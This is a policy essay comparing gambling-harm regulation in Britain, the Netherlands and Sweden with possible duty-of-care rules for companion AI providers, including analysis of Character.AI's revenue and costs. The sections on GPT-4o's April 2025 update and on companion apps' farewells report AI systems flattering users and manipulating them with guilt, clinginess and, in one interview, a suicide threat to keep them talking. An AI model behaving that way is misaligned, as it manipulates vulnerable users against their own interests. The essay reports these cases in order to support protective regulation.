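VIP schemes give high-spending customers extra bonuses, hospitality or a personal manager, like the one Lee Gibson had at Betfair. Since October 2020, British operators have had to check that customers can afford their spending, and look for signs of harm, before admitting them. They must also verify the customer's occupation and source of funds, and make a named senior manager responsible for the scheme. These checks address the risk that operators who use revenue to choose whom to reward will pick the customers in most trouble.

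Since April 2025, the statutory levy has required most online operators to pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield (roughly, gross gaming revenue) and most other operators to pay less. The money funds treatment, prevention and research, and the government expected to raise about £100 million a year. But the rate is the same whichever customers the money comes from. An operator that earns £10,000 from a harmed customer pays £110 and keeps the rest, so the levy does little to change how it treats that customer.

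Deposit and loss limits affect revenue more directly, and they can apply before anyone has detected harm. Forrest and McHale list several besides Germany's €1,000 a month. Belgium introduced a limit of €200 a week on each website, though players can apply for an exemption. Finland's state monopoly set a loss limit of €2,000 a month for online slots. The Netherlands has published the most detail on what happened after its limits took effect.

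### The Dutch deposit thresholds

Since 1 October 2024, Dutch rules have required players to contact the gambling operator if they want a deposit limit above €350 a month, or €150 if they are under 24. The vast majority of new players set limits above these amounts before the change, but fewer than half did afterwards.

Under the second rule, the regulator treats net deposits above €700 in a calendar month, or €300 for players under 24, as a sign that the player can no longer afford to gamble. The operator should then, in principle, block further deposits until the month ends. It can lift the block only if it has grounds to assume that the player can bear the cost.

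The Netherlands Gambling Authority's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* compares records from 29 operators before and after the change.

| Measure | Before October 2024 | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts above the net deposit threshold | 9.7% | 3.8% in October 2024; 2.2% in March 2025 |
| Accounts losing over €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of gross gaming revenue from those accounts | 74% | 21% |
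| Average monthly loss per active account | €116 | €81 |
| Monthly searches for the 100 most-searched illegal sites | 765,000 | 941,000 |

The authority had no control group, so something else could have caused part of the change. A rise in gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 may have contributed, but large losses had already fallen in the last quarter of 2024, as soon as the new rules began. The number of accounts losing about €300 or €700 a month also grew, as one would expect if the thresholds were limiting players' losses. The new rules are therefore the most likely reason large losses on licensed accounts became rarer. Because both rules began on the same day, it is harder to tell how much each contributed.

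Enforcement probably contributed too, since the share of accounts above the threshold fell again after the regulator criticised operators' affordability checks in February 2025.

The fall from 74% to 21% is less dramatic than it looks, partly because gross gaming revenue subtracts winners' gains from losers' losses. Suppose an operator has 100 accounts. Four lose €2,000 each, 95 lose €50 each and one wins €2,000. The losers lose €12,750 in total, and the operator keeps €10,750 after paying the winner. The four largest losses equal 74% of revenue but 63% of all losses.

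Players also moved into a lower band. Someone who used to lose €2,000 a month and now loses €700 no longer counts as a large loser, but the operator still earns €700 from them. Applying the revenue shares to the average losses gives a rough estimate of this effect. Revenue from accounts losing over €1,000 fell from about €86 to €17 per active account, while revenue from all other accounts rose from about €30 to €64. Operators therefore lost about €69 per active account from the top band and made up about half of it from the rest.

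All these figures are per account, not per person. Dutch players have about 2.5 accounts each, and a player with three accounts could deposit €2,100 a month without crossing any threshold. The average number of accounts per player did not rise after the change, which suggests that most people weren't evading the limit this way, but a small group of heavy gamblers could have done so without noticeably changing the average. The authority did not measure debt or health, so its figures can't be used to estimate how much harm the limits prevented.

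### Illegal sites and the 59% figure

Searches for illegal gambling sites rose by 23% after the limits took effect, and the Dutch regulator concludes that the illegal market has grown. Searches are a rough measure, since the same person may search repeatedly or never place a bet. But in the first quarter of 2025, 93% of surveyed players visited only legal sites in an average month, and the regulator found no significant drop in that share after the limits were introduced.

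The channelling rate is much lower when measured by revenue. Evans (2026), in *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue*, reports the regulator's estimate that licensed operators took 59% of gambling revenue in 2025. Their share was 54% in 2024, when the limits applied for only the last three months, so it rose in the first full year of the limits. This increase counts against blaming the limits for the low licensed share, as critics could easily do.

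It might have risen further without the limits. The estimates are also uncertain, because the authority said in its earlier report that, for technical reasons, it could not yet calculate the licensed share of money. The evidence is consistent with the limits causing some heavy gamblers to move to illegal sites, but it doesn't show that the limits caused the whole 41% that licensed operators don't get.

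The gap between 93% of players and 59% of money suggests that a few people lose a great deal on illegal sites. Evans also reports that players on illegal sites appear to lose more on average than players on licensed ones. If the limits pushed even a few of the heaviest gamblers to illegal sites, some of the people who most need protection would have lost it, even though their licensed accounts would show lower losses.

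The licensed industry withstood the limits. Total revenue was 16% lower in May 2025 than in September 2024. It fell less than losses per account because the number of active accounts kept growing. In the first half of 2026, licensed operators earned about €670 million, 11% more than in the previous six months, though the football World Cup may have helped. 1848.nl's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026* (2026) reproduces a letter in which the government told parliament that the licensed online market was stabilising.

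### What heavy users are worth to a companion AI provider

No provider appears to have published the share of its revenue that comes from harmed users. A hypothetical example can show how a provider's pricing affects that share.

Suppose a firm has 90,000 light users, who talk to their companion for 15 hours a month, and 10,000 heavy users, who talk for 150 hours. Computing costs 1 cent per hour of conversation, which is close to what Character.AI's published averages imply. The table compares three ways of charging, each used alone, and ignores other costs. It assumes heavy users spend $20 a month on in-app purchases and light users spend $1.

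| Source of income | Light user: income minus computing | Heavy user: income minus computing | Share of income from heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscription at $10 a month | $10.00 − $0.15 = $9.85 | $10.00 − $1.50 = $8.50 | 10% |
| Advertising at 2 cents an hour | $0.30 − $0.15 = $0.15 | $3.00 − $1.50 = $1.50 | 53% |
| In-app purchases | $1.00 − $0.15 = $0.85 | $20.00 − $1.50 = $18.50 | 69% |

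With a flat subscription, a heavy user is worth slightly less to the firm than a light one, so the firm has a reason to reduce heavy users' hours. An intervention that halved every heavy user's time would save the firm 75 cents a month on each of them. But if more than about 8% of them cancelled as a result, the lost subscriptions would outweigh the savings, so the firm also has a reason to avoid annoying them.

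If the firm relies on advertising, halving a heavy user's time cuts its income by $1.50 and its computing costs by 75 cents, leaving it 75 cents worse off. In-app purchases are the revenue source most like gambling, because a small group of users can provide most of the income and one person's spending may have no upper limit.

Heavy users are not necessarily harmed, as the housebound widow shows, and someone who uses a companion much less could be spending more than she can afford. A provider would need to match its payment records to an independent measure of harm to find out how much it earned from harmed users.

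### Character.AI's income and costs

Character.AI's chief executive declared August 2026 revenue of $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, Rijo reports. The company charged $9.99 a month for premium features in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. If every subscriber paid that price, about 280,000 people, or 2.3% of the 12 million monthly users, provided more than half of the revenue. The declaration doesn't give the number of subscribers, and subscribers aren't necessarily heavy users or harmed ones.

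PYMNTS put total revenue in 2025 at about $30 million a year, or $2.5 million a month. Revenue therefore roughly doubled by August 2026. Most of the increase came from advertising, the part that depends on how long people stay in the app.

Advertising still didn't cover the cost of computing. If 12 million people really spent two hours a day on the service, advertising earned about a third of a cent per hour, while computing cost about 1 cent. On these averages, the 20-year-old student who talks to his companion for 120 hours a month would bring in about 42 cents from advertising and cost about $1.20 in computing. If he paid nothing, the company would save money by helping him cut down. If he paid $9.99 a month, it would still earn almost $9 from him after computing, and its main financial risk would be losing his subscription.

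These are rough averages. Subscribers may see fewer advertisements, in which case the company earns more per hour from everyone else. A free user who talks for hours may also subscribe later. Still, the figures show that a provider doesn't always profit from heavy use, whereas a gambling operator usually profits from heavy gambling.

The company had already cut its computing costs by using cheaper chips and adapting openly available models instead of building its own. Bot Mutiny puts these costs at $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026. But the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, so even free computing would not have made it profitable. Salaries and benefits cost about another $2.5 million a month.

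Other companion apps may be in better financial shape. According to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), they earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, a page from the investment research company Sacra, puts Chai's annual revenue at about $40 million from over 10 million users, or around 33 cents per user per month. That is less than Character.AI's 44 cents, but Chai uses smaller models that cost less to run. Replika has far fewer users and earns more from each, mainly through subscriptions. A duty that restricted advertising would therefore affect these companies very differently.

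### Spending caps and upselling

A spending cap would protect people who run up large bills for in-app purchases. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) cites the case of a woman who discovered that her husband had spent $10,000 on purchases for a virtual girlfriend. With a cap of $100 a month, spending that much on one app would have taken him more than eight years.

The Dutch rules suggest a gentler version that would require the provider to contact the user at one spending threshold and block further purchases at a higher one. Checking whether the user could afford to spend more would be harder to justify. A gambling operator may ask for proof of income from someone who deposits thousands of euros, but few people would accept that request over a $60 voice pack. A fixed cap would be simpler, though it would stop some people from spending money they can easily spare.

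A cap on purchases would not help the student, who loses sleep and misses classes while paying $9.99 or nothing. Providers could also replace the lost income with more advertising, which would give them more reason to keep people talking. A regulator that capped purchases would need to watch for that shift.

A ban on upselling to flagged users is easier to defend. It is the closest equivalent to the British ban on marketing and bonuses, and it does little harm to users flagged by mistake, who would miss upgrade offers for a few months but could still buy an upgrade. The provider could therefore apply the ban at a low threshold.

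A ban on marketing to harmed users would have to cover what the companion itself says. Otherwise, a provider could stop sending promotional emails to a lonely user while her companion promoted a paid voice feature by telling her how much it would love to hear her voice. Figueroa wants the law to separate commercial from non-commercial conversation and to prohibit undisclosed promotion within emotional exchanges, even on paid services. That would protect every user, whether or not the provider had detected a problem. But disclosure might not be enough for someone who is already attached, because a clearly labelled offer from a companion may still be hard to refuse.

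A limit that applies only to flagged users also gives the provider a reason to flag fewer people, as British gambling operators have. Suppose the limit reduces each flagged user's spending by $2 a month in the hypothetical service with a million users. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one would cut the number of flagged users from 57,500 to 14,900 and recover about $85,000 a month in sales, but the detector would miss another 3,000 harmed users. A regulator could reduce this incentive by testing detectors independently, or by banning the most aggressive sales methods for all users.

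### Refunds, surrender of profits and a levy

Under a refund rule, a provider would return what a user had paid after the point when it should have acted. The Betsson case offers some precedent. One of the judges' worries in Gibson's case was that winners might lose their winnings, which doesn't arise with companion AI. But the user has received a service, and providers could fairly object to refunding someone who was content at the time.

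For most people, a refund would also be small. If the provider spent six months ignoring clear signs that the student was in trouble, he would get back about $60, or nothing if he used the free version. That is trivial compared with a failed year at university. Refunds would therefore mainly help the few who overspend on purchases. Compensation for harm to someone's health or education would have to come from a lawsuit or a separate scheme.

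A more basic problem with surrender of profits is that the provider may be making a loss. New York's second companion law lets the attorney general make a provider give up profits from breaking the rules on features for minors, but Character.AI could have argued that it had no profits to give up. A rule based on revenue would avoid this argument, but a provider that surrendered all its advertising revenue from the student would still pay only about 42 cents a month. That is too little to make a company hire a trained member of staff, so a regulator would have to set fines well above the revenue at stake.

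The stronger reason for taking the revenue is that a provider shouldn't keep money it earned by ignoring a warning. That may justify the rule when the sums are large, as with the $10,000 of purchases. For smaller sums, calculating the revenue from each flagged user could cost more than the money recovered.

A levy on revenue is easier to collect, and loss-making companies would still owe it. At the British rate of 1.1%, Character.AI would have owed about $58,000 for August 2026. Companion apps earned $150 million from mobile users in one quarter, on which the same rate would raise $1.65 million, or $6.6 million over a year if revenue stayed at that level. That would be too little for a treatment service, but it could pay for surveys of harm and trials of interventions, which providers have little reason to fund themselves.

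A levy is harder to apply to general assistants. Many people pay for ChatGPT to help with work, and the same subscription also covers its use for companionship. A levy on all of OpenAI's revenue would include income from work use, while a levy limited to dedicated companion apps would exempt ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used. A regulator could charge such companies according to the share of conversations that are personal, but it would need an independent way to estimate that share.

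As in gambling, a flat levy wouldn't reward a provider for harming fewer people. A regulator could vary the rate with the level of harm, though this would work only once researchers had agreed how to measure it.

### Whether a loss-making provider could afford the duty

Intervening would probably have cost Character.AI little compared with the losses it already had, although other companies could cite its bankruptcy as evidence that a duty of care would put them out of business. If Character.AI had flagged users at the same rate as the hypothetical service and called each of them for six minutes once a year, the calls would have cost about $290,000 a month, or about 3% of its monthly loss. Longer calls, repeated contact and detection would have added to this cost.

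The cost of giving up revenue is harder to estimate. Suppose 5% of the company's users were flagged and it could earn nothing from them. If they spent as much on average as other users, it would lose $265,000 a month. If they accounted for 40% of revenue, which is possible because so few users pay, it would lose $2.1 million a month. Nobody outside the company can say which figure is closer, and a regulator would need to know before choosing a strict rule.

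A company that is running out of money is also more likely to neglect its duties. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*, reports that Character.ai had only 18 employees left in October, six of them on the safety team, and expected to keep only eight through the bankruptcy. Six people would struggle to watch over 12 million users, however good their software. The company still had about $59.4 million in cash, though, and insurers had reimbursed some of its legal settlements.

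The sale could increase the pressure to raise revenue. The winning bid of just over $32 million is about six months of revenue at the August rate, and the buyer will have to close a large gap between income and costs. Two obvious ways would be to show more advertisements and sell more to existing users. According to PYMNTS, 40 state attorneys general asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions to a sale. The company says the buyer is committed to its existing standards. The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December 2026 if the court approves.

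Bankruptcy would also weaken a duty to pay refunds. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. A user owed a refund for months when the company ignored his condition might have to join its other creditors instead of asking the new owner to pay. A rule that stopped the provider from taking the money would protect him better.

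A company that can survive only by earning money from people it harms should arguably close, but a sudden closure could distress many users who were doing well. A regulator could require providers to set aside enough money to close gradually. Character.AI's cash would have covered about seven months of losses at the August rate, which would have been long enough for a gradual closure if the company had reserved the money.

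## Removing incentives to maximise engagement

A provider that needs money may deliberately make its companion harder to leave. Ordinary product testing can also gradually have this effect, even if no one at the company intends harm. Capping what flagged users pay would not prevent these gradual changes, because they affect the product for everyone.

### How testing can prolong use

Engagement is how often, how long and how intensively people use a service. Software companies often try to raise it with A/B tests, in which they give a random group of users a new version and compare them with users of the old one. In a companion app, the process could work like this:

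1. A designer suggests that when a user says good night, the companion should mention something to talk about tomorrow. It seems friendly.
2. The company tries this on 50,000 users for two weeks. Of these, 41% come back the next day, compared with 40% of users with the old version.
3. The company adopts the change, since more people returned and few complained.
4. It tests other small changes in the same way. If ten of them each raise return visits by 2%, together they raise them by about 22%.
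5. It trains the model on the same signals, rewarding replies that users rated highly or that kept them talking. The model may then learn ways of holding on to people that no designer suggested.

Nobody in this example decides to make the app hard to leave. The test results could also look good even if the changes seriously harmed a few people, for example by keeping 1% of users awake until 3 a.m. while mildly pleasing everyone else.

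### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has documented a case in which user feedback helped make a chatbot worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic, so that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

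OpenAI trains the model partly by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the buttons may explain only part of the problem.

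OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

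The case shows how training on ratings can produce flattery. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model to maximise the time users spent with it, although OpenAI compared usage patterns, among other things, in A/B tests.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. In May 2025, its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. That October, it published estimates of how many users showed signs of such reliance and said it would start testing new models for it as standard. Outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI keeps these promises, because a blocked launch usually leaves no public trace.

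### What companions do when users say goodbye

The best evidence that companion apps prolong conversations concerns farewells. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of them. The share could exceed half in the longest conversations, so the most engaged users give an app the most chances to respond to a goodbye.

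The researchers then tested six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye. The companion replied manipulatively to 59% of the farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, never did so. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a legally stated social purpose) and sold no premium extras at the time. This is consistent with the idea that commercial incentives may encourage manipulation, but a single app can't establish it.

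To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with a randomly assigned reply, either neutral or one of five manipulative ones modelled on the apps. In a separate experiment, people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
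| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people longest and did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit. A company that ran A/B tests would therefore have good reason to keep it, even though competition might discourage the company from making a companion that begs or threatens.

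People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while some of the other replies provoked anger. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if they might hurt the chatbot's feelings.

An extra 80 seconds is not harmful in itself. The participants were also new to the chatbot and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the experiment can't show what such replies do to someone who has used a companion every night for a year. The audit also doesn't show that companies wrote these replies on purpose. A model trained on human writing may imitate clingy lovers from fiction, and on some apps other users create the characters, but the effect on the person trying to leave is the same either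 way.

### Later audits of companion apps

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) looked at whole apps instead of single replies. The study recorded scripted visits to Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi and found 276 "dark patterns" across the five apps. These are design features that benefit the company at the user's expense, intentionally or not. Many were familiar sales tricks, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X".

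Other features were closer to gambling. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and had levels that tracked the relationship and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". Linky also had slot machine games and a game in which users spent the currency on random draws of rare cards. When the researchers told the companions they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, most expressed sadness or asked them to justify the decision.

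The count is a rough guide to how manipulative an app is, because it counts a small "X" the same as a guilt-inducing message. The annotators sometimes disagreed about when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. The visits were short, and the apps may have changed since they took place in November 2025.

Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One said her companion's farewell made her reconsider deleting the app. Another kept getting jealous notifications while she visited her boyfriend. When a third tried to leave a Character.AI companion based on a character from a book, it threatened to kill itself.

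Some of the companions' behaviour would be harder to regulate. Participants described companions that ended every message with a question, which kept the conversation going but is also what an attentive friend might do. The accounts of sixteen volunteers can't show how common any of this is, but they show that pressure to stay can continue well beyond the first few messages, the only ones the two audits could examine.

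### British rules that change the game for everyone

Britain regulates the design of online gambling as well as the treatment of individual customers. Since October 2021, a spin on an online slot machine must last at least 2.5 seconds, and games may not offer features that speed it up or celebrate a "win" smaller than the stake. According to Wiggin, on 17 January 2025 the Gambling Commission set a five-second minimum for other casino games and banned automatic repeat betting (autoplay) on all online products. *Gambling Commission Tightens Gaming Machine Rules To Reduce Harm* (2026) reports that the Commission will also ban features that speed up results on physical gaming machines from 2027.

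The government also limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin from 9 April 2025, and to £2 for 18- to 24-year-olds from 21 May 2025. Physical machines already had stake limits, while online customers had in theory been able to stake any amount.

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compared the six months before the 2021 rules with the six months after. The share of slots sessions lasting over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, and the share of accounts losing more than £1,000 a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%. Players showed no sign of staking more to make up for slower games or of moving to other products.

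These improvements are small, and the Gambling Commission had no comparison group. Total sessions grew so much that the number lasting over an hour rose by about 6%, even though their share fell. Many players were unaffected because they already played at a slower pace. The Commission couldn't tell whether problem gambling became less common, because the official survey changed its method between 2018 and 2021.

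Better evidence about speed comes from a trial described by Riley and colleagues, in which researchers randomly assigned 1,002 experienced online gamblers to normal or slower roulette. The slower group gambled less money, though they spent more time playing. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* describes an older study of physical machines in which slower games made little difference, but people using machines with a $1 maximum bet lost less and played for less time.

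Slower play can help gamblers because it reduces the number of bets they place. Delaying a companion's replies has no obvious benefit for users, and a provider that copied gambling's speed rule in this way might keep them up later.

It is too early to judge the stake limits. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, before the limits began. Slots revenue rose by 12%, to £773 million, while the number of active accounts rose by 6%, so the average account lost about 6% more. Revenue might have risen faster without the limits. Revenue per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, but some operators had changed how they measure a session. The Commission expects an independent evaluation to report its first findings by the end of 2026.

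### When a rule for all users works better

A provider can change a feature for everyone or only for the users it flags. In the hypothetical service with a million users, extending a protection from the 57,500 flagged users to everyone would reach the 2,000 harmed users the detector missed, but it would also affect 940,500 unharmed users. If the protection helps every harmed user equally, extending it is worthwhile when each of those 2,000 gains at least 470 times as much as each unharmed user loses.

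A ban on manipulative farewells easily passes this test, because most people lose nothing when a companion lets them leave. The student who talks to his companion until 4 a.m. might find it easier to stop at 1 a.m., and the housebound widow could still talk all afternoon. The provider would not need to read anyone's messages or decide who is vulnerable, so it would gain nothing by flagging fewer people.

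A three-hour daily limit fails the test because it would take an hour a day from the widow, and from many others like her, to help a much smaller number of people. A general ban on warmth would also be a poor choice, since warmth comforts some users and deepens the dependence of others. A rule on farewells would not detect the student's missed classes, so someone would still need to notice him.

Leaving a feature off by default is a compromise when some people want it. A companion could, for example, send unprompted messages only to users who had switched them on. Apps often do the reverse. Rauh and colleagues found notifications on by default, and Linky and Paradot paid users in-app currency to enable them. A rule on defaults would have to ban such payments, or most users would soon have notifications on again.

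Several American states already ban some manipulative features for minors. One difficulty with extending the ban on guilt-inducing farewells to adults is that some adults choose possessive characters for role-play, and Linky has a category for them. The law could let such a character be as jealous as the user likes during the story, but require the companion to drop the role when the user clearly wants to leave.

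### Does Swedish law put care before profit?

Design rules cover only the features a regulator has thought of. A broader approach is to change how the company makes decisions, for example by requiring it to put users' welfare before profit when the two conflict.

Swedish gambling law is not a precedent for ranking social and health considerations above profit. The Gambling Act's duty of care, as quoted by the administrative court in Linköping (Förvaltningsrätten i Linköping) in a case about the operator Videoslots, doesn't mention profit. The Swedish Gambling Authority says in its guidance that social and health considerations must "permeate the business", which is weaker than saying they come first.

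Swedish courts and the regulator disagree about how much the section demands. The regulator appealed one ruling because the court had found no concrete directives for action in the section. According to SoloAzar, the regulator believes that operators must act promptly and themselves limit gambling to counteract harm. Gaming Intelligence's *Court finds that the iGaming operator fully complied* reports that a court cleared the operator RoarVegas in June 2026 and ruled that the duty was clear enough to punish "clear and obvious violations".

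A law that put care for users first would have to state this priority explicitly. It could forbid providers to keep a feature that increases use or revenue once they have good reason to believe it harms users. This rule would be narrower than a general promise to care, and a regulator could check compliance against the provider's own test results.

### Changing incentives inside the company

A ranking in law would achieve little if nobody inside the company had the information or power to apply it. The table lists four other measures that could help, how a company might evade each one, and what would reveal the evasion.

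| Measure | How a company could evade it | How that would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal priority for care | Avoid collecting evidence of harm, so that no conflict ever appears on paper | Records of product decisions that discuss revenue but never welfare |
| Safety staff who can stop a release | Call changes too minor to review, or appoint someone who never objects | Changes in behaviour with no matching review; no refusals despite complaints from testers |
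| Pay not tied to time spent | Reward return visits, messages or subscriptions instead | Bonuses that still rise and fall with use |
| Wellbeing measures in product tests | Run tests too small or short to find harm, or measure only satisfaction | Test plans that could not have detected a plausible harm |
| Disclosure of experiments | Call an experiment a gradual release, or bury it among thousands of trivial ones | Server records of who received which version that don't match the disclosures |

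The GPT-4o case shows why safety staff need the power to stop a release. OpenAI's testers noticed something was wrong but could only advise, and the people making the decision had seen encouraging numbers. The power would have to cover small updates too, since OpenAI had expected this one to be fairly subtle. A refusal could last until the company had run a further test, which would limit the harm from a mistaken refusal. The staff would also need protection from dismissal for using this power.

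Changing how the company pays staff is worthwhile but probably has less effect. A product manager who gets no bonus for increasing the time users spend on the product may still own shares that gain value as use grows, and will still want to keep their job at a company that depends on subscriptions.

Measuring wellbeing in product tests could do more, because large providers can detect effects that academic researchers can't. Suppose a new version seriously harms 2% of users, lowering average wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations, as in the earlier example. A provider would need survey answers from about 39,000 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If one in ten users answered, it would have to invite 390,000 per version, which is feasible for an app with 12 million users but not for a small one.

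The provider would also have to follow people for long enough, because harm that develops over three months won't appear in a two-week test. People who are doing badly may not answer, so the provider should compare response rates between versions. It should also check whether more people got much worse, as well as looking at the average.

Disclosure would make the other measures easier to check. For each significant experiment, a provider could tell the regulator in advance what it was changing and measuring, then report the result and what it decided. If a version raised both use and distress and the provider released it anyway, the regulator would have a record of that choice. Providers could reasonably object to showing competitors their plans, so publication could wait a year or so.

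### Does long use show that people value the product?

Providers can reply that people return to products they like, just as readers finish a good novel quickly. A companion that isolated people talk to for hours may be giving them something they can't get elsewhere. A rule that treated all heavy use as suspect would insult the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and would be bad for isolated users such as widows.

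But return visits alone don't prove that people value a product. In a second farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, people's curiosity rose by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and they stayed longer, but their enjoyment didn't change. A provider that measured only time spent would have counted this as an improvement.

Several measurements would help to separate value from compulsion:

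- **Planned and actual time.** The provider could ask some users how long they intend to talk, then compare the answer with what they do. The Gambling Commission looked at something similar for slots and found that the 2021 rules did not significantly change players' ability to stick to their intended time.
- **Judgement the next day.** People who value a long conversation should usually still be glad of it the next morning.
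- **Use without prompts.** The provider could switch off unprompted messages, daily rewards and emotional farewells for a random group. If people valued the companion for itself, most of their use should continue.
- **Attempts to stop.** Repeatedly deleting the app or overriding a self-imposed limit suggests that someone is using it more than they want to.
- **A voluntary break.** The provider could randomly assign willing heavy users to two weeks off or to normal use. If those who took the break slept better and saw more of their friends, their earlier use was probably costing them something.

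The widow would probably do well on most of these measures. The student might plan to stop at 1 a.m., stay until 4 a.m. and regret it when he woke up.

Some harmed users would look satisfied. A person whose companion flatters them or confirms a delusion may plan to talk all night, do so, and be glad the next day that they did. To detect the harm, a provider would need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's own judgement of the companion, such as a clinical interview.

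## Supervising and enforcing the duty

A provider could write a convincing policy for measuring harm and acting on it, and then change very little. Gambling regulators have dealt with this problem for years, and a regulator of companion AI could learn from their mistakes and their tools.

### What 52 Swedish operators promised

In February 2020 the Swedish Gambling Authority gave licensed operators a month to submit action plans for their duty of care. *What do they say they are doing?* (Lakew and Lindner, 2025) scored 52 of these plans on eight subjects, from 0 (missing) to 4 (excellent). The median plan scored 1.94, just under "fair".

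Operators' plans were strongest on monitoring customers and identifying risk, with an average score of 2.67. They averaged 1.62 for proactive contact, such as personal messages and check-ins, and 0.44 for explaining the risks of particular games, which 73% of the plans left out. About a quarter of the plans left out staff training, although the Gambling Act requires it.

Some promises committed the operator to very little. One plan let customers raise their deposit limit if they said they were in control and could afford it, which someone with a gambling problem might well say. The shortest plan was half a page long, and several operators described improvements they intended to make later.

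A low score doesn't prove that an operator neglected its customers, because Lakew and Lindner read the plans but did not observe what staff did. They also scored plans on more than the law's narrow definition of the duty requires, and the plans are now more than six years old. High scores also call for caution because longer plans tended to score better (the correlation was 0.71), which could reflect more careful thinking or just more writing.

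Nearly all the operators covered rules that the law states explicitly, such as checking customers' ages and not letting them gamble on credit. Lakew and Lindner therefore recommend measurable requirements and suggest standard templates. Templates would make plans easier to compare, but they would also help an operator produce a good plan that it never follows.

### Why Dutch evaluators called the system naive

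*Three Years of Legal Online Gambling* (Blom, Boiten and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation commissioned by the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, rated operators' performance of their duty of care "insufficient". It called it "naive" to make companies responsible for players while they sell an addictive product and compete for market share. An operator that intervenes firmly may lose the player to a less strict competitor, so each has a reason to do as little as it can. Companion AI providers would have the same incentive.

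Supervision was weak too. The Dutch regulator had noted that operators weren't fulfilling the duty, but by October 2024 it had published no sanctions for this. Its staff did not inspect the parts of gambling sites that only logged-in players see. The law allowed them to open accounts as ordinary customers, but the regulator was reluctant to have employees use their own personal data, had no power to create false identities and did not want to hire an agency. The evaluators themselves opened two accounts with each of the 25 active operators.

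The evaluation barely measured effects on players, so it can't show how much harm the weak supervision caused. It also predates the deposit rules of October 2024, and the regulator has since become much more active. NL Times' *Dutch regulator hit Unibet with record €4 million fine* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the regulator fined Unibet's owner €4 million, its largest penalty against a licensed operator. Some players had deposited thousands of euros a day. Unibet checked incomes only weeks later and used pop-ups that players could easily dismiss, according to DutchNews' *Gambling watchdog fines Unibet €4 million for failings* (2025).

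Such penalties arrive late. In May 2026, the Dutch regulator, Kansspelautoriteit, imposed a fine of €886,000 on the operator 711 for failing ten players between February 2022 and June 2024, more than four years after the earliest failures. Kansspelautoriteit (2026) found shortcomings in how 711 analysed their play, intervened and spoke to them.

Operators now seem to be doing more. The evaluators had found that operators' power to start the process of excluding a player against their will did not work as intended. The Kansspelautoriteit has since reported a sharp rise in these exclusions from 2025, but stricter rules and stricter enforcement came so close together that their effects cannot be separated.

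### Betfred's seven-day gap

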